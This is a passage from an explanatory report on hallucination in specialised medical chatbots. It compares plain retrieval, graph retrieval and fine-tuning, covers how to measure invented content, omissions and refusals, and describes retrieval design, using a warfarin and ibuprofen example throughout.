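# Does retrieval reduce hallucination in specialised medical question answering? Plain retrieval, graph retrieval and supervised fine-tuning compared

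## How a medical chatbot comes to invent content, and three ways to supply it with knowledge

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions from patients and clinicians in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which is software trained to write text from an enormous quantity of existing writing, including medical papers and health websites. These models get a great deal of medicine right, but they also produce false statements, called hallucinations, in the same confident wording.

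A chatbot for one medical specialty needs detailed knowledge of a narrow field, which its builders can supply in three main ways. In plain retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a trusted collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model along with the question. Graph retrieval draws on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between entities such as drugs and diseases. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example questions and answers before it is used, rather than giving it extra material with each question. How much any of these methods can do about a false statement depends on what caused it.

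### Writing one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out, a model is therefore a probability distribution over whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

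P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Suppose a model has written "While you are on warfarin you can safely take" as part of an answer. Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The next token might begin "paracetamol" or "ibuprofen", and the model's weights determine how likely each is. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. The model generates text this way without looking up any facts. Whatever it can state without being given a document is its parametric knowledge.

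Both endings of that sentence are grammatical and sound like something a pharmacist would say. A model reproduces grammar and medical tone reliably because its training text contains millions of examples of them, but that text may include only a few mentions of a particular dose limit. Once the model writes a wrong drug name, every later token depends on it, and the next sentence may well give a plausible reason for the error.

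Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a bound. They imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

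where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For a stranger's birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is usually small after the first stage of training. If a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will generate false ones, even when its training text contained no errors at all. One consequence concerns facts with no pattern behind them: the model should get wrong at least the fraction of them that appeared exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appeared once, one expects invented dates for at least a fifth of birthdays.

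Some medical facts are as arbitrary as birthdays, but others follow a pattern that a model can learn. The danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin follows from ibuprofen's drug class, and that pattern recurs across many texts. The number of paracetamol tablets that should worry a patient on warfarin can't be inferred from the surrounding text. By this argument, a model should be more likely to invent doses, dates and references than general advice.

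Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often encourages guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

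### Four causes of a medical hallucination

A medical hallucination is any model output that is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, in a way that could alter a clinical decision. A wrong dose would therefore qualify, while a wrong journal volume number rarely would. The definition covers bad inferences and outdated advice as well as made-up facts. It does not cover mere omissions, which can hurt patients just as badly and must be measured separately.

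The simplest cause is a missing fact. The model's weights do not contain it, so the model produces something likely instead. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between facts a model has encoded and facts it knows. A fact is encoded if the model usually reproduces it when given the text that originally surrounded it. It is known only if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, in two wordings and in both directions. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. A medical parallel would be a model that lists ibuprofen when asked what interacts with warfarin, but omits warfarin when asked about the risks of ibuprofen. A document in the prompt could help whether the fact is missing or only hard to recall. The distinction matters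 more for training, because a model that has already encoded a fact needs better access to it rather than more data.

An outdated fact is harder to notice because real evidence once supported it. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) give the example of long-term antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 systematic review concluded that better trials were needed to tell whether they worked. The 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against antibiotic resistance. A model may have trained on both versions. The older one has had longer to spread through websites and later papers, and Vladika and colleagues suspect that this repetition fixes it more firmly in the model's weights. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026)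 adds that a confident rationale can hide the problem, because the evidence it cites was valid under the earlier standard.

Sometimes a model has the relevant, current facts but reasons from them incorrectly. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge-based hallucinations, where the model lacks factual support or doesn't use it, from logic-based ones, where the inference is invalid. A model might state correctly, in separate conversations, that ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) and that NSAIDs are risky with warfarin, and still tell a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine. Giving the model more documents on either fact would not obviously help.

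The remaining cause is misread text, where the prompt contains the correct information but the answer departs from it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models updated guideline text and describe how answers can still go wrong. An answer may keep the superseded advice, drop a condition on which patients qualify, or misapply the change. Causes can also combine. Vladika and colleagues note that a model may disregard an up-to-date passage and answer from its weights, in which case an outdated fact in the weights has caused the misreading.

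### One question put to four systems

Suppose a patient on warfarin asks whether they may take ibuprofen after surgery. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises against it unless a doctor has agreed, because the combination makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days may slow clotting. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* explains that NSAIDs such as ibuprofen can stop platelets from clumping, damage the lining of the gut and increase the patient's sensitivity to warfarin. The patient guide for Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, lists recent surgery and NSAIDs separately among the things that may raise the risk of bleeding (the guide is reproduced in a document on the U.S. Courts website).

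The base model, with nothing added, answers from parametric knowledge. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen is so widely documented that a good model will probably warn against ibuprofen. It is more likely to get the paracetamol limit wrong. Borth Surgery's *Warfarin*, an undated leaflet from a Welsh general practice, tells patients only to keep to the recommended dose, and a model trained on many such pages may repeat this looser advice.

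With plain retrieval, the system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this with the embeddings of stored passages and copies the closest few, perhaps five, into the prompt. If the NHS passage is among them, the prompt includes the dose limit and the words about a doctor's agreement. But the question also resembles passages about stopping warfarin before an operation, and if all five are about that, the model gets no information about painkillers.

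Graph retrieval first picks out the entities (ibuprofen, warfarin, surgery), then follows the relations between them. One relation records that ibuprofen is an NSAID, and another that NSAIDs raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. A builder could take both facts from *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*. The system puts the linked facts into the prompt as a short list. It can find the connection even when no single passage names both drugs. However, a basic relation doesn't include conditions such as "unless a doctor has agreed", so the builder has to store them explicitly.

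To fine-tune a model, developers collect questions and good answers, perhaps from an anticoagulation clinic, and adjust the weights until answers of that kind become more probable. When the patient asks a question, the fine-tuned model, like the base model, writes its answer from its weights alone. It may have learned from the clinic's answers to rule out ibuprofen, offer paracetamol and ask about the operation, but it has no passage to check the dose against.

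The table shows what each method could remove if it worked as intended. The base model has no column because the three methods are meant to repair it.

| Cause | Plain retrieval | Graph retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Yes, if the collection holds the fact and the search finds it | Yes, if the graph holds the entities and the relation | For facts that the training examples teach |
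| Outdated fact | Yes, if someone keeps the collection current | Yes, if someone corrects the relations | Until the guidance next changes |
| Failed reasoning | Only where a passage already contains the conclusion | In part, because the path joins the facts | In part, if the examples show sound reasoning |
| Misread text | No | No, though short facts leave less to misread | In part, if the examples include passages and correct uses of them |

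The row for misread text deserves the most attention, because retrieval can add errors of this kind. A base model answering a short question has almost nothing to misread. Retrieval adds several hundred or several thousand words, so the step that can supply a missing fact also gives the model more text to misread. Whether a system gains on balance depends on how often its base model lacked the fact and how well it uses the retrieved text. Keeping that text "current" is also demanding. The NHS page on warfarin, last reviewed in April 2022, was due for review again in April 2025, and a builder who copied it once and never returned would eventually be storing an outdated fact.

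Developers can combine these methods. Li and colleagues call systems that search both passages and a graph "hybrid RAG", and a team can also fine-tune the model that receives the results.

### Fluency, coverage and invented content

Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is useless, so an evaluation of a medical chatbot must consider at least two quantities besides false statements. Fluency is how natural and readable the answer is. Coverage, or completeness, is the share of the necessary points that the answer includes.

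For the warfarin question, suppose that a clinician requires five points: no ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement, the reason (bleeding), paracetamol as the alternative, the limit on paracetamol, and the added risk from the recent operation. A refusal covers none of these but invents nothing. A system that pastes in the NHS wording also invents nothing and covers four, but its answer reads like an extract and leaves out the surgery. A third system covers all five in a warm, well-organised paragraph, then adds that ibuprofen is safe again ten days after the operation, which no guidance supports. This answer is the best of the three on fluency and coverage, but it is the only one with a claim that could put the patient back in hospital.

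The quantities need not always conflict. A passage that contains the paracetamol limit can both raise coverage and prevent an invented number. They conflict when the supplied evidence doesn't address a point. If no passage or relation covers painkillers in the weeks after surgery, for example, the system can leave the point out, admit that it has no source, or write something plausible. Omitting the point or admitting the gap lowers coverage, and an admission may also make the answer read less smoothly. Writing something plausible risks an invention that the patient can't easily detect.

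## How to count invented content, omissions and refusals

Evaluations need to count false statements, omissions and refusals separately. Before the chatbot answers, clinicians write down what a good answer must contain. Graders then split each answer into claims, check each claim against the retrieved passages and current medical knowledge, and record omissions and refusals.

### Must-have points

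Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, did this for 201 questions that people had asked K Health, an online clinic. Six physicians wrote full answers for a lay reader, using reference works but no language model, and a seventh reviewed them. Six other doctors, with suggestions from GPT-4, divided the answers into single statements, about eight per answer. They marked 892 statements "must have" and 697 "nice to have". All this took roughly 450 hours and cost almost $30,000, or about $150 a question. The marked statements give a simple measure:

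completeness = must-have points that the answer contains ÷ all must-have points

The "nice to have" statements don't enter the formula, so a short answer isn't penalised for leaving out background. Must-have points need careful wording when treatments are alternatives. For a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, a doctor may recommend an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of blood-pressure drug), but not both. If each drug were a separate point, an answer that recommended both would score highest, so the doctors wrote a single point that requires one or the other.

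A rating scale takes less work. Graders still need a reference answer, but nobody has to break it into separate points. On the five-point scale in *HealMed* (2026), a 5 means that the answer provides all the essential information, a 3 means that it omits something useful, and a 1 means that it misses the central point. However, a developer can't tell from a 3 which point was missing.

### Splitting an answer into claims

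A language model usually splits each answer into claims, and how it does so has a large effect on the result. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared three splitters on the same 300 answers, which a model had expanded from doctors' replies on a Reddit forum. FActScore, which was developed on biographies, produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, while the paper's own method, also called MedScore, produced 13.6 and VeriScore produced 3.9. A single false claim would therefore be about 3% of the claims in an average answer with FActScore and 26% with VeriScore.

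Medical prose is hard to split into separate claims because so much of it is conditional. One of the doctors' sentences said that if a patient's tests were rare, the clinic might recommend a specialist. FActScore turned this into several claims, including "The tests are rare", which the doctor had only supposed. The claim about the specialist lost its condition. For warfarin, the same fault would turn "no ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed" into "no ibuprofen". Splitters also repeat claims, so one error is counted several times, and they extract sympathetic remarks that can't be confirmed in any reference work.

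Huang and colleagues checked by hand the claims that three tools produced when splitting up the same three answers. They judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers are a small sample, and although VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims, it found no claims in 15% of the 300 answers. Anyone comparing two chatbots should use the same splitting tool for both and have a clinician read some of its output.

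### Ten claims, checked twice

Each claim needs two checks, which give two different scores:

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims

factuality = claims that are true ÷ all claims

Suppose the patient on warfarin asks a chatbot with plain retrieval about ibuprofen after surgery. The chatbot retrieves five passages, including an out-of-date leaflet on paracetamol, and gives an answer that contains ten claims.

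| Claim | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin makes bleeding more likely | Yes | Yes |
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID | Yes | Yes |
| Paracetamol is a safer painkiller for you | Yes | Yes |
| Your recent surgery adds to the risk of bleeding | Yes | Yes |
| Warfarin slows blood clotting | Yes | Yes |
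| You can take the full packet dose of paracetamol for as long as you need it | Yes (old leaflet) | No |
| Ibuprofen can damage the lining of the gut | No | Yes |
| Ibuprofen can stop platelets from clumping | No | Yes |
| Ibuprofen is safe again ten days after the operation | No | No |

Faithfulness is 7/10 and factuality is 8/10. The paracetamol claim is faithful to its source but could still harm the patient. The claims about the gut and platelets came from the model's weights and happen to be right. Scoring faithfulness alone would reward the paracetamol claim and penalise the other two.

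The number of hallucinations in this answer depends on the definition. Three claims lack support in the passages and two are false. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts any claim that is unsupported or medically false, which would give four. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) checks claims against the source document first, then checks only those that fail against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia confirms the claims about the gut and platelets, one hallucination remains, because the paracetamol claim passed the first check. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also classes an incomplete answer as a hallucination, so the missing paracetamol limit would count as well. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for equally good chatbots.

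The checking method matters as much as the definition. Afzal and colleagues had people with medical backgrounds rate the factual correctness of 20 answers that models had written from expert-selected passages. Their average rating was 87 out of 100. FActScore, using only Wikipedia, gave 38. A language model that reasoned step by step, with access to the passages and Wikipedia, gave 100. A smaller model that tests whether one text logically follows from another gave 83. The raters estimated an overall score instead of counting claims, so we shouldn't expect an exact match, but 38 and 100 would lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers.

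### Refusals and long answers

The example answer covers four of the five points that the clinician required, so its completeness is 4/5. For errors, Manes and colleagues count how many of the physicians' statements an answer contradicts, and they note that an empty answer gets a perfect score. (Their count also misses inventions on any subject that the physicians didn't mention.) An evaluation therefore needs a third figure:

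abstention rate = questions that the system declines ÷ all questions

Refusals can distort the other scores considerably. In *K-QA*, GPT-3.5 alone covered 56.2% of must-have points and contradicted 27.9 statements per 100 questions. With retrieval, its completeness fell to 50.5% and its contradictions to 17.9, but it answered only 89% of the questions. Dividing both figures by 0.89 gives a completeness of about 57% and about 20 contradictions per 100 answered questions. On the questions it answered, the version with retrieval was therefore about as complete as GPT-3.5 alone and contradicted the physicians less. Even this comparison may favour retrieval, since the declined questions could have been the hard ones. Comparing the two versions on the questions that both answered would be fairer.

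Answer length causes a similar problem. Suppose a short answer makes four claims, one of them false, and a long answer makes twenty, two of them false. The short answer has fewer errors (one against two) but a higher error rate per claim (25% against 10%). Some studies report a third measure, the share of answers with at least one error, which especially penalises long answers. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 64% chance.

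Whether errors are counted per answer or per claim matters here because the methods being compared change how much a model writes. In *K-QA*, GPT-3.5's answers grew from 61 words to 96 with retrieval. Errors per answer are closer to what a patient experiences, whereas the rate per claim better reflects the system's reliability. A study should report both, along with the average number of claims per answer.

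### Separating the search from the writing

When an answer from a retrieval system is wrong, the search may have missed the right passage or the model may have misused it. Two further measures test the search alone:

context precision = retrieved passages that are relevant ÷ all retrieved passages

context recall = needed points that the retrieved passages contain ÷ all needed points

Suppose three of the five passages in the warfarin example were about painkillers or bleeding after surgery, and two were about stopping warfarin before an operation. Context precision is then 3/5. If none of the five passages gave the correct limit on paracetamol, context recall is 4/5, and the developer knows to fix the search before rewriting the prompt. The outdated leaflet counts as relevant, so neither measure would show that it is outdated.

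*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tests both the search and the answer. It uses text matching to check whether any retrieved passage contains the reference answer. A model judge then scores how closely the chatbot's answer keeps to the passages, with a threshold of 0.7 out of 1. The two tests sort every question into one of four groups. The shares below are for 59 questions about US preventive-care guidelines, which the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered using three retrieved passages per question.

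| | Answer keeps to the passages | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the reference answer | Effective use: 49.2% | Information blindness: 8.5% |
| Passages lack the reference answer | "Lucky guess": 33.9% | Correct rejection: about 8% |

The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, although the search had found the answer to only 57.6% of them. Sivakumar and colleagues call this 14-point gap the "Accuracy Fallacy". At least some of the correct answers must have come from the model's weights. Such an answer may be right today, but it won't change when someone updates the collection, and a clinician can't trace it to a source. Subtracting the "effective use" share instead widens the gap to 22 points, because a system can also find the answer and fail to use it.

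The paper describes the 33.9% as correct but ungrounded answers, but its sorting rule doesn't include a test of correctness. The figures imply 42 correct answers in total, while "effective use" and "lucky guess" together contain 49 answers, so at least seven of those 49 were wrong. The matching test may also have missed passages that gave the answer in other words, in which case some "lucky guesses" were properly grounded. With only 59 questions, the sampling error on the 33.9% is about 12 percentage points either way. The result is good evidence that accuracy scores can hide ungrounded answers, but only weak evidence of how common such answers usually are.

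### Exam marks and word overlap

Many studies report accuracy on multiple-choice medical exams. As Huang and colleagues point out, these exams test knowledge, while hallucinations occur in free text. A model that picks "paracetamol" from a list earns the mark without having to state a dose, a duration or a reason, any of which it might have invented. Exams also reward the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, unless wrong answers lose marks.

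*K-QA* included MedAlpaca, a model trained specifically on medical material. It covered 31.4% of must-have points, compared with 47.6% for Mistral, a general model of the same size, and contradicted the physicians twice as often. Manes and colleagues suggest that training suited to exams and short answers prepares a model poorly for patients' questions. Both models are old and small, so this doesn't show that medical training is harmful in general.

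Scoring on open-ended cases can also be too generous. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases. It listed the correct diagnosis among ten possibilities 42% of the time, but put it first only 12% of the time. Counting any of ten guesses as correct is therefore a poor measure of what the model would tell a patient.

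Word-overlap scores have a different fault, which is that they can rate a dangerous answer above a correct one. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference text in the same order, allowing gaps, and scores the match from 0 to 1. If the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", the answer "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" scores 0.91, although following it could cause a bleed. The correct answer "Avoid ibuprofen while on warfarin" scores 0.36. In *RAG-X*, Llama's word overlap was slightly higher with the whole guideline than with retrieved passages (0.34 against 0.32), but its accuracy was much lower (54% against 71%).

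The same weakness affects research on hallucination detectors, programs that flag suspect answers. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), detectors look far better when researchers identify wrong answers with overlap scores than when they use a judge validated against people.

Comparing meanings is better than comparing words, but many dangerous errors are close in meaning to the truth. Pandit and colleagues generated false answers to medical research questions and found that models had the most trouble detecting those closest in meaning to the correct answer. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.625 on the hard cases. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) Newer models would probably do better. Letting the models answer "not sure" made their flags more reliable, and builders can easily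 do the same.

### Clinicians as graders

Someone still has to decide what is true and which omissions matter. The usual standard is a panel of clinicians who grade independently, without knowing which system wrote each answer. This blinding matters because a grader who expects retrieval to help may score its answers more generously. Removing system names isn't always enough, since citations or a distinctive layout can reveal the system.

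A study should also report how far its graders agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when most claims are correct. If two graders each mark 90% of claims as correct at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For *K-QA*, three physicians judged whether answers contained or contradicted 402 statements. Any two agreed 83.2% of the time, and a version of kappa for more than two graders gave 0.70.

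In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each graded 200 answers, including 15 control items used to compare the experts with one another. The researchers removed one expert as an outlier. This is a useful safeguard, but researchers who remove a grader should report it, because excluding someone who disagrees with the others raises the reported agreement.

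Physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 67% to 95% across the five kinds of clinical task that Buckley and colleagues examined. When only two or three doctors grade the answers, one method's lead of a few points over another could disappear with a different panel.

### Model judges

Grading by clinicians is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. Judges do best on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 fixed items about one model's responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health studies and found a median agreement with experts of 83% and a median kappa of 0.78, based on only 13 and 10 studies respectively. One of the reviewed studies had a raw agreement of 80% but a kappa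 of only 0.59.

Broader judgements are less dependable. Buckley and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges, and none matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point marking scheme, Gemini gave the same score as the physicians 68% of the time, and the other two did so 28–30% of the time. The judges' average marks for the same responses ranged from 57% to 74%, so changing the judge could move a chatbot's score by 17 percentage points. A smaller judge's agreement with physicians on these cases rose from 46% to 61% after further training on 93 responses that physicians had scored.

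Omissions seem particularly hard to count. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether answers to patients' questions were incomplete. The models' AUC, the probability of ranking a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. When a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. For example, in an answer to a pregnant woman's question about lifting weights, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the model flagged a missing list of symptoms that should make her stop.

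That study has its own weaknesses. Newer models have surpassed its best judge, GPT-5 Mini, which also decided whether the reasons matched. For the larger of its two datasets, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying checklists that clinicians had written. When the judges received the same checklists, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues reasonably set this result aside as circular, but it is consistent with the high agreement on fixed items elsewhere. Models appear to be much better at finding a listed point in an answer than at deciding what belongs on the list. That is a good reason to pay clinicians to write the must-have points, even if a model does the marking.

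Judges also have biases that can favour one method over another. The review by Li and colleagues lists preferences for the first answer in a pair, for longer answers, for fluent but weak reasoning and for output from related models. A fine-tuned chatbot with a polished style could score higher because of the preference for fluency, even if it is no more accurate. Researchers can randomise the order, hide which system wrote each answer, control for length and use several judges. Buckley and colleagues found that their three judges did not systematically prefer their own answers, but a judge may still miss an error if it has the same gap in knowledge as the chatbot. A judge that has proved reliable on factual accuracy may also be useless for assessing completeness. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

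### How health studies evaluate their systems

Few studies of retrieval in health care follow the whole procedure. A scoping review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) examined how 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026 evaluated plain and graph retrieval. Only 47 tested the search separately from the final answer, and 116 didn't check whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers. Even if those 116 studies show that a system became more accurate, they can't show that the retrieved evidence was the reason.

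Human graders took part in 94 of the studies, and 26 of these reported how well the graders agreed. Model judges appeared in 41, and only 15 of these described any measure against bias. Only 45 studies ran formal safety tests, which ranged from general harm ratings to checks for dangerous drug combinations. Some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but readers can't tell which ones did.

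The evidence is weakest for graph retrieval. All 27 graph studies in the review evaluated the final answers, but only 11 examined intermediate results, such as the facts retrieved from the graph, and only six tested whether the graph itself was accurate or complete. In the other 21, a wrong answer about warfarin, for example, might come from a false relation in the graph or from the model misreading a true one, and each would need a different fix.

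## How to build plain retrieval over a medical collection, and where it has worked

To build plain retrieval, a developer has to choose the documents, split them into passages, set up the search and write the model's instructions. An error at any of these steps can lead to a false or incomplete answer, and later steps rarely correct the error.

Three published systems differ in the medical material they cover. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) covers iodinated contrast media, which make blood vessels and organs easier to see on CT scans. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented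 Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) uses a German guideline on mouth cancer.

| | NICE guidelines | Contrast media | Mouth cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words | Guidelines, hospital protocols and papers, rewritten as questions and answers | One guideline of 156 pages |
| Passages | 10,195, mostly of 200–600 tokens | 66, of up to 600 tokens | About 400 tokens each |
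| Search | By meaning and keyword, then reranking | By meaning and keyword | By meaning and keyword, then reranking |
| Passages in the prompt | 10 | 4 | 5 |

### Choosing and dating the sources

A collection should cover the questions that people will ask and exclude advice that is no longer current. Lewis and colleagues downloaded 2,164 NICE documents on 16 July 2025 but kept only the 300 full guidelines. They left out the technology appraisals, in which NICE assesses new medicines, so a search about a recently approved drug might return nothing relevant. In the warfarin example, the collection included an old leaflet, so the chatbot repeated its outdated advice on paracetamol.

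Each passage therefore needs a source, a version and a date, so that the builder can find and replace it when the guidance changes. Replacing a passage doesn't require retraining, but someone has to keep checking for changes. Vollmer and colleagues ran their tests in 2025 and 2026 using the German guideline, which dates from March 2021. The guideline's age couldn't lower their scores, because the reference answers came from the same guideline, but a real patient might have received advice that was five years old.

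Wada and colleagues stored question-and-answer entries, drafted by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and revised by two radiologists, instead of the original documents. Such entries are easy to search because they resemble users' questions. However, a drafting model can invent a dose, which the chatbot would then repeat as if it came from a guideline. Two radiologists could hardly check 10,000 entries against their sources, though they can check 66.

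### Splitting documents into passages

Lewis and colleagues first converted the guidelines to a format that preserves headings, lists and tables. They split the text at its main headings, divided any piece longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. They overlapped the parts of each divided piece by 50 tokens to reduce the chance of losing meaning at the boundary.

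Splitting a document badly can separate a recommendation from the label that gives its strength. In the German guideline, grade A means that doctors "shall" do something, grade B that they "should", and grade 0 that they "may". If a table lists treatments in one column and grades in another, and the split puts the grades in a different passage, the model receives a treatment without its grade and may present an option as a firm recommendation. This would have mattered for 17 of Vollmer and colleagues' 50 questions, which asked about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence. The remedy is to keep each recommendation and its label in one passage, even if that passage is longer than usual, and to repeat the column headings whenever a long table is divided.

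Layout can affect meaning too. One NICE recommendation lists two groups who need two thyroid blood tests: children, and adults whose thyroid problem may come from the pituitary gland. A line below the list adds a third test if the first result is low. The line applies to both groups, but a model judge applied it only to children and marked down a correct answer. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake.

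The exact method of splitting may matter less than keeping such units whole. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (Li and Zhu, 2026) changed one part of a retrieval system at a time. The average score across three sets of tasks was 46.7 with separate passages, 47.1 with overlapping passages, and 47.5 when the system searched short passages but returned the longer passage around each match. These differences are small, and the system ran on Llama 2 13B, an old model with a limited ability to use long prompts.

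Passage length had a larger effect on a chatbot for heart failure patients, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot retrieved text from a single educational website, The Heart Hub. Retrieving ten paragraphs found 83% of the sentences needed for the reference answers, while retrieving 30 single sentences found 72.5%, though the ten paragraphs may have contained more text. The chatbot's final answers to factual questions also contained 75% of the reference words when the model received whole web pages, compared with 63% when it received extracts. If the pages are short, a builder may not need to split them.

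### Searching by meaning and by keyword

Lewis and colleagues compare the embeddings of a question and a passage by scaling each one to a length of 1, multiplying the corresponding numbers, and adding the results. A higher total means a closer match. Comparing embeddings lets a question about "blood thinners" find a passage about "anticoagulants", although they share no words.

Medical training alone doesn't make an embedding model good at search. On the heart failure website, BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, placed the right page among its top seven for only 37% of the factual questions. An ordinary keyword search managed 69%. MedCPT, whose training included matching searches to biomedical articles, reached 94%. (Zhang and colleagues used the version of MedCPT that reads the question and the page together, which gave it a further advantage.)

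General embedding models are often competitive with medical ones. In Li and Zhu's tests, the medical model MedCPT and the general model BGE did about equally well on biomedical research questions (57.1% and 56.9% correct), and BGE did better on a broader exam. In *MedDiscover*, Patel, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) compared MedCPT with a general OpenAI model on papers about metabolic disorders. They found no significant difference in context precision or recall, although answers were more accurate with MedCPT. An embedding model's language may limit retrieval more than its specialty does. According to the review *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (2026), medical systems commonly use embedding models designed mainly for English. Vollmer and colleagues used a multilingual model for their German guideline.

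Keyword search usually relies on a formula called BM25. It rewards a passage for containing words from the question, gives less credit for each repetition and adjusts for the passage's length. Rare words count for more, according to this weight:

weight of a word = ln((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5) + 1)

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Among the 10,195 NICE passages, a drug name that appears in 20 would have a weight of 6.2 and a word that appears in 5,000 would have a weight of 0.7, so a match on the drug name counts almost nine times as much. This is useful in medicine, where two drugs in the same class can have similar embeddings but different doses. However, keyword search doesn't recognise synonyms, so a search for "blood thinners" would miss a passage that uses only the word "anticoagulants".

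### Ranking the results

One way to combine the two searches is a weighted average:

score = a × semantic similarity + (1 − a) × word overlap

Both measures must first be on the same scale, such as 0 to 1, because BM25 scores have no fixed maximum. The weight a determines how much meaning counts relative to exact words. Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen after my operation while on warfarin?", and the search returns two passages:

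| Passage | Semantic similarity | Word overlap | Score with a = 0.4 | Score with a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People on anticoagulants should avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers unless a doctor agrees" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| "Stop taking warfarin five days before your operation" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

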